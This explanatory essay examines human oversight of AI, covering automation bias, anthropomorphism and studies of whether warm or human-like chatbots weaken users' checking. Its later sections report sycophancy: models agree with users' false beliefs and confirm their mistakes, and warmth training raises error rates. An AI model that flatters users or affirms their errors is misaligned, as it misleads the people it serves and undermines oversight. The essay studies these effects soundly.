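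Users get less practice at spotting errors when a model is more accurate. An officer who reviews 50 recommendations from a model with a 10% error rate will almost certainly come across an error. With a 2% error rate, she has a 36% chance of seeing none, and she may conclude that the model doesn't make any. Seeing more errors would not necessarily teach her to catch them, either. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* reports an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

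A system that is harder to oversee can still be safer in normal operation. If the officer catches half of the first model's errors, 5% of its decisions remain wrong. If she catches none of the second model's errors, only 2% of its decisions are wrong. But this advantage lasts only as long as the second model stays accurate. If an update raises its error rate to 20%, all of those errors reach claimants, because she stopped checking when its record was good. In *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) similarly warn hospitals against depending on clinicians' watchfulness to make AI safe.

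### When it is rational to follow the machine

People who accept a machine's error have not always reasoned badly. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* summarises the case against routine human review, which is that physicians often dismiss accurate recommendations in favour of their first impressions, and so may introduce errors when they review a system that outperforms them. Shaw and Nave agree that surrender to a system's judgement is "not inherently irrational", because a statistically better system can deserve deference.

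A participant in the tutoring study who accepted every verdict would have been right 80% of the time, more often than either group averaged, but would also have had the worst possible over-reliance score. In the first block of the heart-sound experiment, physicians would have gained about nine percentage points by following every AI recommendation.

Some of their later mistakes are even defensible. A physician might be right 75% of the time on her own, with errors unrelated to the AI's. If the AI really is 96% accurate, the two will disagree on 27% of recordings, and the AI will be right in 89% of those disagreements. She should therefore defer to it unless she has a special reason not to.

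By the third block, the AI is right only half the time. She now disagrees with it on about five recordings in ten, and she is right in three quarters of those disagreements. But she would also expect to disagree with it that often if the AI were still 96% accurate and she were guessing. Without learning the true diagnoses, she can't easily tell whether she or the AI has got worse, and only the AI has an impressive validation figure. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers are better placed to detect such a decline, since they can track results over many patients.

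Deferring to a system is defensible only if the system is highly accurate on the cases at hand and the user has good evidence of this. Someone who always followed the heart-sound AI would have been right half the time, no better than chance. The participants in Shaw and Nave's third experiment who received feedback had less excuse than the physicians, because they could see that the chatbot's answers were often wrong. They still followed 58% of the wrong ones.

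Deference can also be rational for the user but bad for others. The welfare officer saves five minutes by not opening a file, but the claimant may lose a month's income. If *L* includes the claimant's loss, checking can be worthwhile even at an error rate of 2%. Checking can also be worthwhile at such a low error rate when a few errors are much more serious than the rest, or when a system's most accurate recommendations are discriminatory, as in the Joint Research Centre's experiment. High average accuracy also does not excuse missing an error the officer could have found in seconds, such as a claimant's age that contradicts the date of birth beside it.

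### The same errors without a human-like machine

Most of these systems had nothing human about them. The heart-sound AI gave the physicians a single word, "normal" or "abnormal", and the hiring and lending models displayed plus and minus signs. None of them had a name or voice, or made conversation.

Older studies found similar effects with simpler aids. According to *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020), experienced physicians in a 2004 study of mammograms failed to overrule wrong computer advice in 33% to 48% of cases. In a 2003 study, physicians who received occasional wrong advice on electrocardiograms were far less accurate than they were unaided. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* mentions drivers who followed their navigation systems into rivers and an experiment at Volvo in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car crash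 into an object on the road.

Anyone who claims that a chatbot's friendliness or its use of "I" makes people less critical must therefore show that people accept more wrong answers from it than from a plain display with the same content. Shaw and Nave's experiments cannot show this, because everyone who received AI advice received it from a chatbot. In the tutoring study, on the tasks where the AI was wrong, participants without tutor training were wrong 54% of the time with no AI and 76% of the time with a bare verdict on the screen. If a chatty assistant gave them the same verdicts and they were wrong 80% of the time, its manner could account for only about four points of the 26-point increase over working without AI.

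## What people attribute to a model they treat as a partner

If a chatbot's human-like manner makes people check its answers less, this is presumably because it changes what they believe about the chatbot. Anthropomorphism means attributing human qualities, such as feelings, intentions or understanding, to something that is not human. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, distinguish it from anthropomorphic design, which means giving a system human-like features such as a name or a voice. Designers control only the features, so a user can attribute no human qualities to a chatbot with a cheerful voice, or attribute intentions to a spreadsheet that has no voice at all.

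Freire and colleagues use the word "anthropomorphism" whether or not the system's workings justify the user's belief. A user who believes that her chatbot remembers last week's conversation may be anthropomorphising it and still be right. They use "the ELIZA effect" for users who read more understanding or empathy into a program than its mechanisms justify. The term comes from ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist with scripted replies.

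### Politeness, admiration and philosophical opinion

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 UK adults talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. At the end, 44% chose to spend a little extra time saying goodbye to it. People are often polite to machines out of habit, and goodbyes were common even among those who had talked to the coldest version of the chatbot, so a goodbye does not show that someone regarded it as a friend. A goodbye still means something, because people who said goodbye also reported being much sadder when conversations ended.

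People can also think a machine is highly competent without believing that it understands anything. Most people completely trust a pocket calculator's arithmetic but don't believe that it understands their taxes. Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) found the same separation in *From tools to thieves*, when they asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like...". The answers generally described AI as capable and warm, but some compared it to a friend and others to a library.

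Some people also conclude, after weighing the arguments, that an AI system may have a mind. They may believe the same thing as someone with an anthropomorphic impression, but they have reasons for it and can say what would change their minds. Kirk and colleagues found that four weeks with a warm chatbot rather than a cold one raised agreement that AI seems conscious by 11 percentage points, and agreement that it really is conscious by 5.

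An overseer does not need to decide whether a model has a mind. Human colleagues have minds and still misread contracts, so someone who thinks a model may have experiences has just as much reason to check its figures. An overseer who is certain that the model feels nothing may still assume that it would warn her before guessing.

### Five beliefs that change what a user checks

Suppose a housing adviser asks a chatbot to summarise a lease for a tenant who is about to sign it. A human assistant would realise that the tenant needs to know who pays for repairs and how to leave early. If the adviser believes the model understands the task this way, she may check each sentence of the summary against the lease but never ask what is missing. Her belief is partly true, because current models can infer a good deal about a request's purpose from its wording. But they can't account for facts they were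 never given, such as the tenant's plan to move abroad in spring, if he mentioned it only to the adviser on the phone.

She may also believe that the model shares her goal of protecting the tenant, and so stop looking for signs that the answer serves some other purpose. Developers train models to follow instructions and be helpful, so the output usually serves the user's stated purpose. But Kirk and colleagues note that this training typically rewards answers that people approve of in short, isolated interactions. *Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) warns that systems may affirm false beliefs to remain agreeable. So if the adviser mentions that the lease looks fine to her, the model may agree when it should have pointed out a problem.

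The company that runs a chatbot can give it instructions that users don't see. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), a study with 22 participants, researchers programmed a chatbot called Day with goals for its conversations. When one participant learned of this, they said they had had "no clue".

If the adviser believes the model remembers, and she corrected it last month on the rules for deposits, she may no longer check what it writes about them. This is safe only if the product saves such corrections. Users can partly tell whether a chatbot has such a memory. Kirk and colleagues found that participants whose chatbot had access to their earlier conversations rated its memory at 84 out of 100, compared with 33 among those whose chatbot did not. But even among participants whose chatbot had no access, the warm versions seemed 13 points more personalised than the cold ones, so warmth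 can give the impression of memory. Memory can in turn suggest other human qualities. Six of the 22 people who talked to Day regarded its recall as a form of agency.

The belief that a model would say so if it were unsure is probably the most dangerous of the five, because it leads users to treat the absence of a warning as evidence that an answer is right. A human assistant who is guessing at a notice period will often admit it, if only to avoid embarrassment later. An adviser who expects the same of a model will check the sentences it hedges and accept the rest. Models sometimes express doubt, but not reliably, so the sentences the adviser accepts may also be guesses.

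Finally, the adviser may believe that the model can answer for its work. A person who writes a summary can explain it a week later and may lose her job over it. An adviser who thinks of the model this way may not record which clauses she checked herself, or may feel that a mistake in the summary is not hers. The belief is partly true, because a model can produce an explanation on request and some products keep a log of its steps. But the explanation is new text that may not describe how the model produced the original answer, and nobody can discipline a model for a mistake. The adviser, her employer or the provider has to answer for it.

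Few workers seem to hold this last belief openly. In Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026), 86% of respondents said they treat AI output as a starting point and "stay responsible for the thinking". Microsoft sells AI products, and respondents may overstate their own diligence. A person can also sincerely accept responsibility for a lease summary without having read the lease.

### The cues that invite attribution

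Chatbots often use phrases that people normally hear only from other people. *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI* (Karami, Lutz and colleagues, 2026) identifies 17 kinds of human-like behaviour in 2,000 ChatGPT responses from the WildChat collection and in answers to 100 prompts designed to elicit such behaviour. These include apologies, "I think", cheerful encouragement, expressions of sympathy and offers of further help.

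In *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies*, DeVrio, Cheng and Egede (2025) interpret their material generously. They count even a refusal that begins "As an AI language model, I cannot" as human-like, because it refers to the system as "I" and seems to assert a right to decline. A sentence meant to remind users that they are talking to a machine can therefore contain a human-like cue. The more basic difficulty they point to is that all language is human. Even if a developer removes the jokes and the sympathy, a chatbot that writes fluent sentences will still resemble a person in that respect.

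Other cues come from the product around the text. A name and a voice make it easier to think of the system as a particular individual, and saved memories give the exchanges a shared history. Many products display intermediate text under a label such as "thinking" before the answer appears. One response quoted by Karami and colleagues begins "Alright, I need to approach this with care", which reads like a conscientious person's private thoughts. A user may conclude that the model has understood the task and checked its work, although the sentence alone is no evidence of either. Xu and colleagues argue that such cues together encourage people to interpret the exchange as a human relationship, even though no single cue is deceptive in itself.

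The experiment by Kirk and colleagues provides better evidence of how much these cues matter than a list of them does, because the researchers varied the chatbot's manner directly. They found a pattern in the internal activations of Meta's Llama 3.1 (the numbers it computes while producing text) that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user. Adding or subtracting this pattern made the model warmer or colder, respectively. They created five versions this way and randomly assigned participants to them.

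Participants rated the chatbot on a scale from tool to friend. Warm versions shifted ratings about 14 percentage points towards "friend" compared with cold ones. Discussing personal rather than political topics shifted them by 6 points, and access to earlier conversations by 3. On average, people still considered the chatbot more of a tool. The effect was strongest for a moderately warm version and weaker for the warmest, whose displays of emotion may have put people off. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was already more than halfway from the unmodified Llama to the moderately warm version.

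The added pattern combined humour, personality, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and interest in the user, so the experiment cannot show which of these mattered most, and it provides little evidence about the effect of the word "I" alone.

*Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) found that an assistant's social style barely changed how much of a mind users attributed to it. But language models played the users, and the results depended on which model was used, so the experiment with real people is much stronger evidence about people.

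### Calling a model a companion

Users also see AI described in human terms before they open a chatbot. Companies such as Replika sell "AI companions", and Anthropic named an agent for everyday work Claude Cowork (Voronoi, 2026). Words like "colleague" and "companion" suggest several of the five beliefs, since a good colleague understands the job, wants it to succeed and speaks up when in doubt.

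*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on such descriptions. In the first, 470 US adults without specialist knowledge of AI watched one of three videos or none. The videos lasted under five minutes and had the same narrator, with similar introductions and explanations of how models learn from data. The machine video explained how a model predicts the next word. The tool video listed uses for a model and gave advice on writing requests. The companion video compared talking to a language model to talking to "a close friend who truly cares about you".

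Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they thought language models had each of 40 mental capacities. Chen and colleagues also asked them how human-like the models are, and statistically sorted the capacities into three groups.

| Average rating | Companion video | Other videos or none |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive capacities | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional capacities | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological capacities | 1.14 | 1.12 |
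| Human-likeness | 2.62 | 2.15 |

The companion video raised the cognitive and emotional ratings by about half a point each. Its viewers still placed emotional capacities near the bottom of the scale, so they had not come to think of the models as people. The machine and tool videos did not noticeably lower attributions compared with no video, which suggests that a short explanation of word prediction may not correct them. Watching any of the videos made people more confident in their ratings.

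Viewers of the companion video rated their trust in the models' output at 4.31, compared with 4.77 among viewers of the tool video. A model can therefore seem more human without seeming more reliable, which is a good reason to measure the two separately.

Part of the effect may come from participants repeating what they had just heard. The companion video ends by calling language models "social and intelligent beings", which goes much further than a product name does. It also shows the model as a robot, while the other videos show a box. Chen and colleagues checked for repetition by leaving out the five capacities that the video had mentioned, and the difference remained. This makes repetition a less likely explanation, but a viewer who hears that a model is a caring friend can still easily guess which answers are expected to questions about its intentions.

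They repeated the experiment nine months later, in August 2025, with 604 new participants and ten of the capacities. The companion video had a similar effect, though participants overall gave the models lower cognitive ratings than before. Some participants answered factual questions with the help of a fictitious AI system before they rated the capacities. Among viewers of the companion video, this lowered the cognitive ratings from 5.83 to 5.41. Half of the system's responses contradicted themselves and half were wrong, so the lower ratings may be a reaction to an unusually bad assistant. The choice of video had no significant overall effect on how often participants followed the system's answers.

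The ten capacities included remembering, knowing and having intentions, which are close to some of the capacities an overseer needs to understand. None involved admitting doubt or taking responsibility for one's work.

### Changing the wording but not the claims

The companion video contained claims that the other videos did not, whereas Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested human-like wording on its own. They edited published articles about language models and recommendation systems into two versions with the same substance. For example, a sentence about what nobody fully understands referred to "how they think and make the decisions they do" in one version and "the mechanisms behind them" in the other. Participants read seven or eight pages of one version and answered questions about AI before and after.

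The 13 measures covered responsibility for harm, loss of human control, the replacement of workers, safety testing and AI's effect on society. For each, Hou and colleagues calculated a Bayes factor, which expresses how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. Unlike an ordinary significance test, it can provide evidence that an effect is absent. When they combined the two technologies, the data favoured no effect of wording on 12 of the 13 measures and were inconclusive on the other, which asked whether AI will match human teachers. The evidence was less clear for language models alone. It favoured no effect on seven measures, was inconclusive on five, and weakly favoured an effect on the one about teachers.

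To test whether people can change their minds about AI in a single sitting, Hou and colleagues gave another group articles warning of catastrophic risks from AI. These readers came to see AI's effect on society as clearly more negative, and they lost confidence in safety testing. Their views on several other questions did not clearly change. The comparison therefore shows that the method can detect some shifts, but it may miss others.

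The two studies are compatible because they tested different things. Chen and colleagues told people that a model cares and then asked about its mental capacities, while Hou and colleagues varied the wording but kept the claims constant, and asked mostly about AI's place in society. The only topic in Hou and colleagues' study that is close to the five beliefs is responsibility for a harm. Participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system by how responsible they were. When the results for both technologies were combined, human-like wording did not noticeably shift responsibility to the AI system.

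Together, the results suggest there is more reason for concern when a company claims its product understands a customer's business than when a journalist writes that a model "thinks". They do not show that wording is harmless over time. In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, a month of conversations with a warm chatbot affected beliefs about whether AI is conscious, while a single conversation had no detectable effect a month later. The participants talked to a system instead of reading about one, so repeated reading might still have no effect.

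### How many people treat models as partners

Survey estimates of how many people treat AI as a partner vary widely with what counts as a partner. Among the 2,028 UK adults whom Kirk and colleagues surveyed before their experiment, 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Most used general-purpose products such as ChatGPT rather than companion apps. The question measured what people used AI for, and someone who asks a chatbot for comfort after a bad day may have no false beliefs about it.

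*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises a 2024 study by Colombatto and Fleming, in which most of a representative US sample attributed at least some degree of conscious experience to ChatGPT, and frequent users did so more. Even a small degree counted towards that majority, and the finding concerns experience, so it doesn't show whether people expect ChatGPT to warn them about its mistakes.

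Cheng and colleagues avoided direct questions by collecting almost 12,000 metaphors between May 2023 and August 2024. To measure how human-like a metaphor is, they used a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit in the sentence better than "it":

human-likeness = log [P("he" or "she") / P("it")]

"AI is a teacher" scores above zero for human-likeness because "he is a teacher" is a far more likely sentence than "it is a teacher". Human-likeness rose by 34% over the period and warmth by 41%. But a metaphor can be human without suggesting a friendly partner. "Thief", which would presumably also score as human, was among the most common answers, along with "tool" and "brain", according to AIhub, a website about AI research.

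The workplace figures are weaker evidence. BriefGlance's *The AI Divide* (2026), a reprinted press release, reports that 41% of employers see AI as a teammate, while only 20% of employees would call it a coworker and 52% view it as a tool. If the figures are right, employers are more likely than employees to think of AI as a colleague.

Some surveys record behaviour that looks like partnership but has other explanations. SurveyMonkey (2026) found that one in four workers who use AI had told a colleague to ask AI before coming to them, but people gave the same advice about search engines. Epoch AI's *One in five workers delegate work to AI*, a survey of 1,106 employed US adults, found that workers used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with minor edits. They may have trusted the AI as they would a colleague, or checked the output and found it good.

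Hayes and Northup write in *AI powers into the workplace* that AI "presents itself to many people as a teammate". They report that frequent users are more engaged, less stressed and more likely to say they belong to a team. "Team" in that question means their human colleagues, so the answers do not show how anyone regards the AI.

None of these figures measures how many users hold the five beliefs. Researchers could survey users about the beliefs directly, for example by asking whether a chatbot would tell them if it were guessing.

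### The case for treating a model as a partner

Treating a model as a partner has practical advantages. Drawing on earlier research, Karami and colleagues write that human-like behaviour can make a system feel more natural, encourage people to engage more fully, and help those who find technology difficult, such as some older people and people with disabilities. Someone who has never written a search query, for example, can ask the system for help as they would ask a person.

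Treating a model as a partner may also improve the user's instructions. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as a search box might type "lease summary". If she were briefing a colleague, she would explain who the tenant is, what worries him and how long the summary should be, and a language model can use all of this. She would also be more likely to treat the result as a draft, ask why it leaves out the repair clause, and request another version. Such questions are part of good oversight, and they may help her catch errors she would miss if she copied the first answer.

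The survey evidence for this is limited. In the *Work AI Index*, a survey by the software vendor Glean, 75% of "high AI achievers" trusted AI as a teammate, compared with 32% of low achievers. Treating AI as a teammate may have helped the high achievers succeed, but they may equally have started to call it a teammate after it worked well for them.

Users can also learn these habits without the framing. Chen and colleagues' tool video advised viewers to give specific instructions, ask again if the answer was unsatisfactory, and refine a draft over several messages. Its viewers were more confident than people who saw no video that they could get a model to do what they wanted (5.39 versus 4.70 out of 7), though nobody tested whether they could. Kirk and colleagues found that people rated warm chatbots as more engaging than cold ones but no more helpful, and most of the engagement advantage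 disappeared within twenty conversations.

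## Whether anthropomorphism weakens scrutiny

The fear that human-like chatbots make people careless rests on a chain of four claims:

1. Human-like cues, such as a warm tone or a voice, lead users to attribute human qualities to a system.
2. Users who attribute human qualities to a system trust it more.
3. Users who trust a system more check its answers less.
4. Users who check less let more errors through.

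Each claim sounds reasonable, but evidence for one does not establish the whole chain. A user may find a chatbot charming and still look up every figure it gives her. A human-like manner could also lead to more unnoticed errors in ways the chain does not describe. Training a model to be warm may change its answers, and calling it a partner may change who feels responsible for them.

### Warmth and voice make a system seem more human

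In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) had 115 people, most of them young adults, each hold 18 short exchanges with a chatbot running on Google's Gemini 2.0. For 58 of them, the researchers instructed the model to show a minimal, medium or maximal level of warmth and of competence. These participants tried every combination and rated each on seven-point scales.

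Compared with minimal warmth, medium warmth raised human-likeness ratings by 1.0 point and maximal warmth by 1.3, but the difference between medium and maximal warmth was not significant. Competence had no significant effect on human-likeness, so a chatbot can seem human without being competent.

A voice has a similar effect. *Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn, Olanubi and colleagues, 2024) tested 2,165 US adults with a simulated language model that either only wrote its answers or also spoke them. People attributed more human qualities to the speaking version. *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) found the same with 1,530 people from four generations. Both studies also compared "I" with "the system" in the model's answers. In the 2024 study, "I" raised perceived accuracy and lowered perceived risk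 in only one context, and in the 2026 study it had no consistent effect, so there is little evidence that removing "I" would solve the problem.

Other cues appeal to some users and put off others. In *Not Like Us, Hunty*, Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2025) showed a model's suggestions to 498 speakers of African American English and 487 speakers of Queer slang, both in standard American English and in their own way of speaking. Speakers of Queer slang felt more connected to the model that used their slang. Speakers of African American English felt no such difference, and one wrote that the imitation "sounds like a joke and not natural".

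Fluent language is itself a humanlike cue. Freire and colleagues call its effect "linguistic pareidolia", after the tendency to see faces in clouds, and argue that people may experience it even when they know they are talking to a program. If they are right, even the neutral chatbot in an experiment seems partly human, so comparing it with a warm one measures only the effect of the added warmth.

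There is therefore good evidence that people attribute human qualities to a model in response to warmth, voice, and explicit descriptions such as the companion video that Chen and colleagues tested. The evidence is much weaker for a model's use of "I", and for dialect it depends on the audience.

### Trust depends more on competence than on warmth

In the experiment by Kadambi and colleagues, warmth raised trust by only about 0.6 points between the minimal and maximal levels, while competence raised it by 2.3 points. Participants also rated the most competent version 3 points more useful than the least competent one, so their trust may have been largely a fair judgement of the answers.

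The remaining 57 participants talked to versions of the chatbot that varied in empathy. Cognitive empathy (inferring what the user thinks or feels) raised both perceived human-likeness and trust. Affective empathy (seeming to share the user's feelings) raised perceived human-likeness by about half a point but had no significant effect on trust.

*The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) examined which human qualities, when people attribute them to a model, are associated with taking its advice. The researchers asked 410 US adults 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, participants saw advice labelled as ChatGPT's and could change their answer. The advice came from people who had answered the questions earlier, which let the researchers control it.

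Participants also rated how conscious ChatGPT is and how capable it is of 20 mental states. The states fell into two groups, intelligence (such as memory, reasoning and planning) and experience (such as happiness, fear and guilt). On a scale from 1 to 100, the average rating was 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience.

People who considered ChatGPT more intelligent took its advice much more often. Those who attributed more experience to it took its advice slightly less often, after the researchers controlled for intelligence ratings. People who attributed more consciousness to it did not take its advice more often, and the data were about 50 times more likely if there was no correlation than if there was a positive one. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may regard an emotional AI system as volatile or biased, at least on factual questions. A user who wants relationship advice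 might react differently.

These are correlations, so they do not show that believing a model is intelligent makes people follow its advice. People who like AI may both rate it highly and accept its advice. The correlations still count against the claim that every human quality a user attributes to a system raises her trust in it. Believing that a model is clever seems more likely to cause over-reliance than believing that it has feelings.

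A voice is more worrying because, in both studies by Cohn and colleagues, people rated the model's answers as more accurate when they could hear them as well as read them, although hearing an answer doesn't make it more correct. By contrast, the speakers of African American English in the dialect study trusted the standard English version more than the one that imitated their dialect. Speakers of Queer slang felt closer to the model that used their slang but did not trust it more.

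### What people do with a warm assistant's advice

In Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang's *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), 407 people in the UK read about Harborview, a fictional city planning a flood barrier. Experts recommend setting aside money for the project's risks, which leaves less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then questioned an assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which argued against the experts, and decided again.

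The assistant used the same prepared arguments with everyone, but its warmth and personalisation varied. Warm versions praised the participant's question and added emojis. Personalised versions explained each point with analogies from the participant's job, studies or hobbies. About a quarter of the participants got both features, a quarter got neither, and the rest got only one.

Participants noticed the differences, but neither feature detectably changed their trust or their decisions. Of those who had first approved the budget, 54% to 60% rejected it after talking to the assistant, depending on the version. The experiment had no group without an assistant, so some may have changed their minds just from thinking about the question again. Even so, participants who used the plain version, which had no praise, emojis or personal analogies, switched as often as those who used the others. This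 fits older evidence on automation bias, in which people followed machines that had no personality.

The plain assistant reduced participants' confidence in the experts most, the opposite of what the argument predicts. Adding only warmth or only personal context made the assistant about 7 points less persuasive on the 100-point scale, but an assistant with both was about as persuasive as the plain one. Yazan and colleagues suggest that praise and tailoring may have looked like attempts to persuade, but they did not test this explanation.

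Finding no detectable change does not prove that there was none. If researchers compare two groups of 200 people on a yes-or-no choice, they can reliably detect only a difference of about 14 percentage points or more, so they could easily miss one of 3 or 4. The neutral assistant was also not very cold, since participants rated its warmth at 4.5 out of 7. Kadambi and colleagues likewise found that trust rose between minimal and medium warmth but not between medium and maximal. Both results suggest that adding warmth to an already friendly chatbot makes little difference. They don't show whether a brusque chatbot would make people more careful than today's products do.

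The flood-barrier scenario also had no right answer, so switching was not necessarily a mistake. And because Harborview does not exist, a bad decision would harm nobody.

The dialect study came closer to measuring whether people check a model's suggestions. Participants watched two videos of less than a minute each, then answered hard questions about details such as the colour of a woman's watch. For each question, they could use the model's suggestion or work out the answer themselves. The researchers promised points for accepting right suggestions and rejecting wrong ones.

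Speakers of African American English used suggestions written in standard English slightly more often, a small difference of 0.12 standard deviations. The difference was smaller for speakers of Queer slang and not statistically significant, although the paper's abstract presents both groups as relying more on standard English. These results cover only the participants who recognised the dialect. Basoah and colleagues also measured each participant's general tendency to anthropomorphise and found no significant association between that tendency and reliance on the model.

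However, Basoah and colleagues cite earlier research in which warm phrases made people rely more on answers worded with medium confidence, and Yazan and colleagues mention a similar effect when users are uncertain. A warm tone may therefore matter most when a user has no strong reason to accept or reject an answer. This is common in oversight, for instance when an officer half-remembers a rule and the model's recommendation sounds plausible.

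### Reported trust and measured behaviour

People's statements about trust predict their behaviour only partly. In the experiment on country populations, participants who said they trusted ChatGPT's advice on the task were more likely to have taken it. The correlation was 0.58, so trust ratings statistically account for about a third of the variation in how often people took the advice. But participants rated their trust at the end, so some may have inferred it from what they had just done. Yazan and colleagues also measured trust after the decision, and acknowledge that they therefore can't establish that trust caused the decision.

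People's stated trust in an AI does not always match their behaviour. Participants who attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT said they trusted it more in general but did not take its advice more often. In the flood-barrier experiment, people who rated their own AI literacy higher trusted the assistant's competence less but were more likely to follow it, perhaps because they were overconfident in their ability to judge its arguments. Colombatto and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a human-like appearance affected people's stated trust more than their choices, which depended more on how accurate the advice was.

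Accepting an answer is also different from failing to check it. To measure checking, researchers would have to record whether people open a source, recalculate a figure or ask a colleague. A 2026 study by Cohn and colleagues came closer by examining how likely people were to verify an answer elsewhere. Baby Boomers were more likely to do so for medication and health disorders, and Gen Z for cooking. But people who intend to check an answer may not do so when they are busy.

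The claim that attributing human qualities to a system raises trust is the weakest of the four. It appears to hold for intelligence but not for feelings or consciousness, and a cue that makes a system seem more human can leave trust unchanged or reduce it. Correlations mostly support the claim that trust reduces checking, but these experiments did not vary trust independently of other factors or record people's checks.

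Some human-like wording, such as "I'm not sure", can make people more careful because it gives them a reason to check the answer. Yazan and colleagues cite a study of a search engine built on a language model, in which first-person expressions of uncertainty reduced both users' trust and their agreement with its answers.

*Humanizing Machines* (Xiao, Ng and colleagues, 2025), a position paper with no experiment of its own, argues that research on anthropomorphism has concentrated too much on over-trust and deception. It treats human-like cues as a design choice and proposes that designers turn them up or down to match what the system can do. This makes sense for cues that carry information, such as an expression of doubt where the model is often wrong. It is harder to apply to a chatbot's general tone, because the same chatbot may be reliable on grammar and unreliable on tenancy law, and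 no single level of warmth matches both.

### When less checking lets errors through

The last claim in the chain, that less checking lets more errors through, is true only if there are errors and the user can recognise them. In the experiment on country populations, the advice was right 62.5% of the time, and the participants' own first answers were right 62.7% of the time. Someone who always followed the advice would have done almost as well as someone who always ignored it. Participants changed their answer in 58% of disagreements, and their final accuracy was 63.1%, not a significant improvement. More suspicion would not have helped them, because they had no good way to tell whether the advice or their own answer was right.

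Even if every claim in the chain is true, the effect at the end may be small, because the effects multiply along the way:

additional errors = rise in trust × checks skipped per point of trust × error rate × share of errors that a check catches

Kadambi and colleagues found that trust rose by 0.6 points between minimal and maximal warmth. The other numbers in this example are invented. If each extra point of trust makes a user skip 5 more checks per 100 answers, 10% of the answers are wrong, and a check catches half of the errors, then the added warmth makes the user skip 0.6 × 5 = 3 more checks per 100 answers. As a result, 3 × 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.15 more errors get through per 100 answers, or 15 per 10,000. This result depends heavily on how many checks users skip per point of trust, which these experiments did not measure. At 25 checks per point, the effect would be five times as large.

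### Warmth can make the model less accurate

The experiments on tone and dialect kept the substance of the answers the same, or nearly so, to isolate the effect of manner on people. A model trained to be warm may also give worse answers, which these experiments could not detect.

In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) tested the effect of this kind of training on five models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1. They took 3,667 pairs of messages from real conversations and rewrote the model's replies in a warmer style while keeping their content. They then trained the five models further on the rewritten replies and compared them with the original models on questions with verifiable answers.

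The warm models made more errors on every kind of question. Their error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.2 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation, and 4.9 on trivia. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, and the average increase was 7.4 points. The paper's abstract reports increases of 10 to 30 points, well above these averages.

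The gap was wider when the user sounded vulnerable or mistaken. The warm models' error rate was 11.9 points higher than the originals' when the message expressed sadness, and 11 points higher when the user stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France. The gap narrowed to 5.2 points when the message expressed admiration for the model.

Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and did about as well on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest one scored lower on general knowledge. Their replies were shorter, but this explained only a little of the difference in error rates. When the researchers trained two of the models on the same conversations in a cold style, the change in error rates ranged from a 3-point increase to a 13-point decrease,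 so further training alone was not the cause. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect.

The experiment, which used models from 2024, shows that training a model for warmth alone can reduce its accuracy. Developers might avoid this loss by also rewarding correct answers. But a company that checks a friendlier version only on standard tests could easily miss the problem.

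A model's loss of accuracy can matter more than any loss of attention by its overseer. In the earlier example, a welfare officer reviewed a model with a 10% error rate, and 7.7% of the final decisions were wrong. If warmth training raises the model's error rate by 7.4 points and she works exactly as before, 12.7% will be wrong. With the original model, only 10.9% would be wrong even if she caught no errors. Few offices would train a benefits model to be warm, but the same arithmetic applies to an adviser who uses a friendly general chatbot.

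### Agreement with the user's own mistakes

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Warmth training strengthened this tendency in the warmth experiment, but the original models had it too, since they also made more errors when the question included a false belief.

Sycophancy is especially harmful to oversight because it produces errors that the user is least able to notice. Suppose an adviser is wrong on 20% of the yes-or-no questions her work raises, and a chatbot is wrong on 10%, independently of her. Both are wrong on 0.20 × 0.10 = 2% of questions. On 90% of her mistakes, the chatbot's answer differs from hers, which gives her a reason to look again. Now suppose she states her view first and the chatbot confirms half of her wrong answers. Both are then wrong on 0.20 × 0.50 = 10% of questions, and the chatbot's agreement makes her more certain of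 each of these wrong answers.

Users may also reward this behaviour. Ibrahim and colleagues cite earlier research in which training on human preferences made models more helpful but less accurate, because the models learned to put users' satisfaction before the truth. Yazan and colleagues cite a study in which people trusted an assistant more when it shared their opinions. Their own assistant never agreed with participants, which they suggest may be why personal context did not raise trust. Agreement could therefore raise trust even though emojis and analogies did not. An experiment that varies tone but not arguments would not detect this effect.

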